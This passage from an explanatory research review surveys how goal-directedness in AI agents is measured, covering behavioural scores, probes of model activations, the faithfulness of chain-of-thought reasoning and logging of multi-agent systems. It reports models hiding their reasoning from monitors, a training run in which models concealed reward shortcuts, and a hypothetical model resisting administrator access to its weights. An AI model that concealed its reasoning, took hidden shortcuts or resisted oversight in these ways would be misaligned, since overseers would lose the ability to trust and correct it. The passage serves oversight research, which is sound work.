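A mouse that can't smell would get a low score for cheese however hungry it was. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with the best it could manage with the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

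In one task, a language model has to choose two blocks from a small set to build the tallest tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, so it needs several to get a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues also ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it can measure. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

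Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres in height and the simulated towers average 18. If the model's real towers average 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. A less capable model could score 1 with shorter towers if they were as tall as its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the pattern is more interesting than the scores. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Models that were more goal-directed on one task tended to be more goal-directed on the others too. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved, but not to the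 level its abilities allowed.

The method relies on the model making a proper effort at the simple task. A model that also held back on that task would look less able than it was, and therefore more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also test only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, which might lead it to stop measuring early. A score of 0.67 doesn't show whether the missing third reflects another goal or no goal at all.

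### What actions leave open

We can't always predict an agent's choices in a new situation, even if we know what it is trying to maximise and have watched it for years. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* and calculate how much remains uncertain.

They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works, and it always picks the one it expects to work better. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40 per cent of the original patients had that level, and nobody has seen how the treatments would work if the others had it too. The AI's choice depends on what its internal model implies about those other patients. The table shows two models that fit all the original data.

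| Patients | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, in the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, in the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. Until then, the two would have behaved identically.

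An observer can rule out a choice only if its best case is worse than another choice's worst case. Of all the original patients given B, 40 per cent had the relevant blood pressure and got better, so B must work for at least 40 per cent of the new patients. The figure for A was 20 per cent, but A might also work for another 60 per cent. Its best case is therefore 80 per cent, which is above B's worst case of 40 per cent, so the observer can't rule it out.

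Now suppose that 90 per cent of the original patients had that blood pressure, and that among them A worked for half and B for everyone, as before. B would then work for at least 90 per cent of patients and A for at most 55 per cent, so the observer would know that the AI would choose B. Past behaviour is a better guide when the new situation resembles the old ones, and Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. If we know only that some feature of the situation will change, but not how, we can't rule out any choice.

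So far the observer has known what the AI maximises, but training may have given it a different goal that happened to correlate with patients' health. Bellot and colleagues show that if we know nothing about how that goal relates to patients' health, we can't predict the AI's choices in a new setting from its past behaviour. If we know that the two usually agree, we can still put a bound on how strongly it might prefer one treatment to the other, though a looser one than before. We therefore can't infer a trained agent's goal from its actions without first assuming something about that goal.

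### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks just like one searching for cheese. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think a measure of goal-directedness can't handle such cases properly.

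MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in both cases, because if nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, the supposed goal predicts its movements no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply for the grid without cheese and object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a grid without cheese provides none. Some situations can't reveal a goal, but an experimenter who wants to know whether the mouse likes cheese can add some to the grid.

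Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or something to eat now. We can always add a condition to a goal, and the behaviour we have seen may fit both versions.

In their experiments, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent in a small grid for reaching any square in a goal region, then enlarged the region. The agent's policy was optimal each time, but its score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies would have done well. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so its goal appeared to be only those squares.

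An experimenter could test this by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent went to others. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, which could also be tested. No series of experiments would settle every possible distinction, but we rarely need that. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. The people who run the server need to know when the model would do this, but they can leave many finer questions about its goal open.

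The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that the score is objective once we fix the suspected goal, the outcomes and the environment, because anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number. This reply is close to Dennett's view of the intentional stance. But the choice of goals to test isn't objective, and a bad choice can hide the goal that matters. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

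The objection about agents that respond to each other is harder to answer. Suppose a mouse smells cheese and sees a second mouse walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the first mouse has to consider what the second believes about it, including what the second thinks the first believes, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. A measure designed for a single agent doesn't capture this, and language-model agents increasingly work in groups.

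Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead. This avoids having to define the goal in advance, but Bellot and colleagues' results also apply here, so a simulation will be a good guide only to how agents behave in settings that resemble it.

### What the activations add

Looking inside the agent might help to distinguish goals or beliefs that would produce the same actions. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt this. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and found that another classifier couldn't predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Different networks can do the same job in different ways, so this result is a good reason not to expect the same sign of a goal in every network. But identifying a network's task from its weights is much harder than probing one network's activations while it works,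 which succeeded with the Sokoban agents.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from actions and activations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and reasoned in writing before each step.

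The agent usually headed for the goal. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of the agent's moves were non-optimal, but 75 per cent of those took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The instructions for these grids may also have influenced it, because they explained at length how keys worked and told the agent that it must pick up the key before it could open a door. The result shows that something besides the stated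 goal influenced the agent, but not that it had a lasting desire for keys.

To find out how the agent represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was on each square from activations recorded just before the agent began to reason. A small neural network classified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 76 per cent on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39 per cent. The neural network may have computed part of the map itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the agent represented. The decoded maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, although the single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position.

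These maps may explain the agent's mistakes. On average across grid sizes, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, so the agent may have been heading for the goal with a faulty idea of where things were. If so, counting its wrong moves would understate how goal-directed it was.

The 58 per cent calls for caution, partly because two of the four directions usually lead towards a goal in open space, so a mistaken move will often be right on a slightly different map by luck. The figure was only 37 per cent in the most maze-like grids, where the agent made the most mistakes. In the reverse comparison, between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The agent evidently had information about the grid that the probe failed to decode.

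Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves all at once:

| What the decoder had to get right | Before the agent reasoned | After the agent reasoned | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the model's next move easier to decode but its longer plans harder. The map was also less accurate after reasoning, with about 60 per cent of squares right, down from 75 per cent. Arghal and colleagues think the model's activations shift during reasoning from the general layout to the next action. Alternatively, the model may no longer need to store the wider plan because it has written it down.

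None of this shows that the agent used what the probes decoded. To test that, the researchers took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different place and copied them into the original run. Copying them into a single layer never changed the agent's chosen move in 456 attempts, which covered both the positions where the probes had worked and the text of the grid. Copying them into every layer at once did change the move, either at the grid text or just before the agent gave its answer. But replacing everything the model has computed from the grid text is almost the same as giving it another grid, so it doesn't show where the model stores its goal.

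The Sokoban researchers had stronger evidence, because they could write a new route into the network and watch the agent follow it. Here, the probes found the goal square, but the prompt contained the letter for the goal, and a model merely describing the grid might represent the goal's position too. We would learn more if someone moved the goal in the activations alone and the agent headed for the new position. That test would still concern a goal the researchers had supplied. Like the Sokoban probes, the probes here could choose only from a fixed list of labels, which didn't include the key.

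Activations may be more useful for noticing when an agent is going wrong. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Llama-2 agent in simulated household and science tasks. In one run, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It searched the shelves, then acted as if there were a drawer that didn't exist. The researchers estimated how promising each step was by letting the agent continue from it many times. Linear probes on the agent's activations could then separate promising steps from failing ones. A supervisor could use such a probe as an early warning, but it would indicate only whether the task was going well, not what the agent was trying to do.

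### What written reasoning leaves out

A language-model agent's written reasoning can help to produce its actions, because the model reads its own text as it writes. This makes the reasoning more promising evidence of the agent's goal than an explanation requested afterwards. But the model also does a great deal of computation that never appears in the text, and it may write a sentence because explanations usually contain one like it. In the grid study, the agent's next move could be decoded with better-than-chance accuracy before it had written a word. An agent may also state an intention that it doesn't carry out, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks again but didn't.

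Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, it had probably used the hint, so a faithful account would mention it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

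A model can follow such a hint without any reasoning, so these figures may be too pessimistic for difficult tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues made the undesirable behaviour hard enough that the model had to work through it in writing, and its reasoning then exposed what it was doing. With enough help, models could still learn to hide their intentions. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the agent couldn't have done the task without it, and worse evidence about simple preferences that can affect a decision without being written down, as many hidden goals might.

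Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking much faster than it was. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

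Anca Dragan also led much of the work on legible motion, in which a robot scores well when an observer correctly infers its goal. The accidental penalty instead favoured reasoning in which an observer would find no sign of a shortcut, whether or not the model had taken one. Both kinds of training shape what an observer sees, but only training for legible motion rewards the agent for giving the observer a true belief.

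### Recording the whole system

A working agent often consists of more than one model. It may search the web, run programs, keep notes from earlier sessions and pass tasks to other agents. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that researchers should try to explain the whole system, because explaining its parts separately may not explain what it did.

An agent's mistakes can take time to show. In one paper's example, an agent misreads something at one step, which affects its reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool two steps after that. The task fails at the seventh step. An explanation of the seventh step alone would make that action look reasonable and miss the original error.

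The explanations of an agent's different parts are also hard to combine. A picture may show which pixels influenced an image model, highlighted words may show what a language model attended to, and a log may list the commands that the agent ran. These explanations have no common scale, so we can't use them to compare how much each part contributed to a failure. We also can't measure each part's contribution by removing it, as some standard methods do, because the planner has no input if the agent can't perceive anything.

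Suppose one agent asks another to find the cheapest supplier, and the second agent reads in an old note that the company must avoid a certain firm. That firm is the cheapest, but the second agent leaves it out and reports the next cheapest. The first agent then places the order. Both agents followed their instructions and notes, and a probe in either model might find nothing unusual. To find out why the company paid too much, an investigator would need the message between the agents, the old note and a record of when the second agent read it.

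Much of what directs a language-model agent is ordinary text in instructions, messages and notes, which a person can read, unlike activations. A complete record of this text can show who gave an agent its goal and whether the goal changed as one agent passed it to another. Such a record is a little like the log of a belief-desire-intention agent, except that a language model doesn't have to act on the text it reads. To find out whether a particular note mattered, someone could delete it and run the task again several times, since a language model's choices can vary from run to run.

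Zhu and colleagues make an argument without running an experiment, so they don't show how much such records would help. They propose testing tools on systems with deliberately planted faults and judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. That seems a better test than asking whether it sounds convincing. It would still be hard to pass in a busy system, where many tasks run at once and people may have to search thousands of entries after a single failure.
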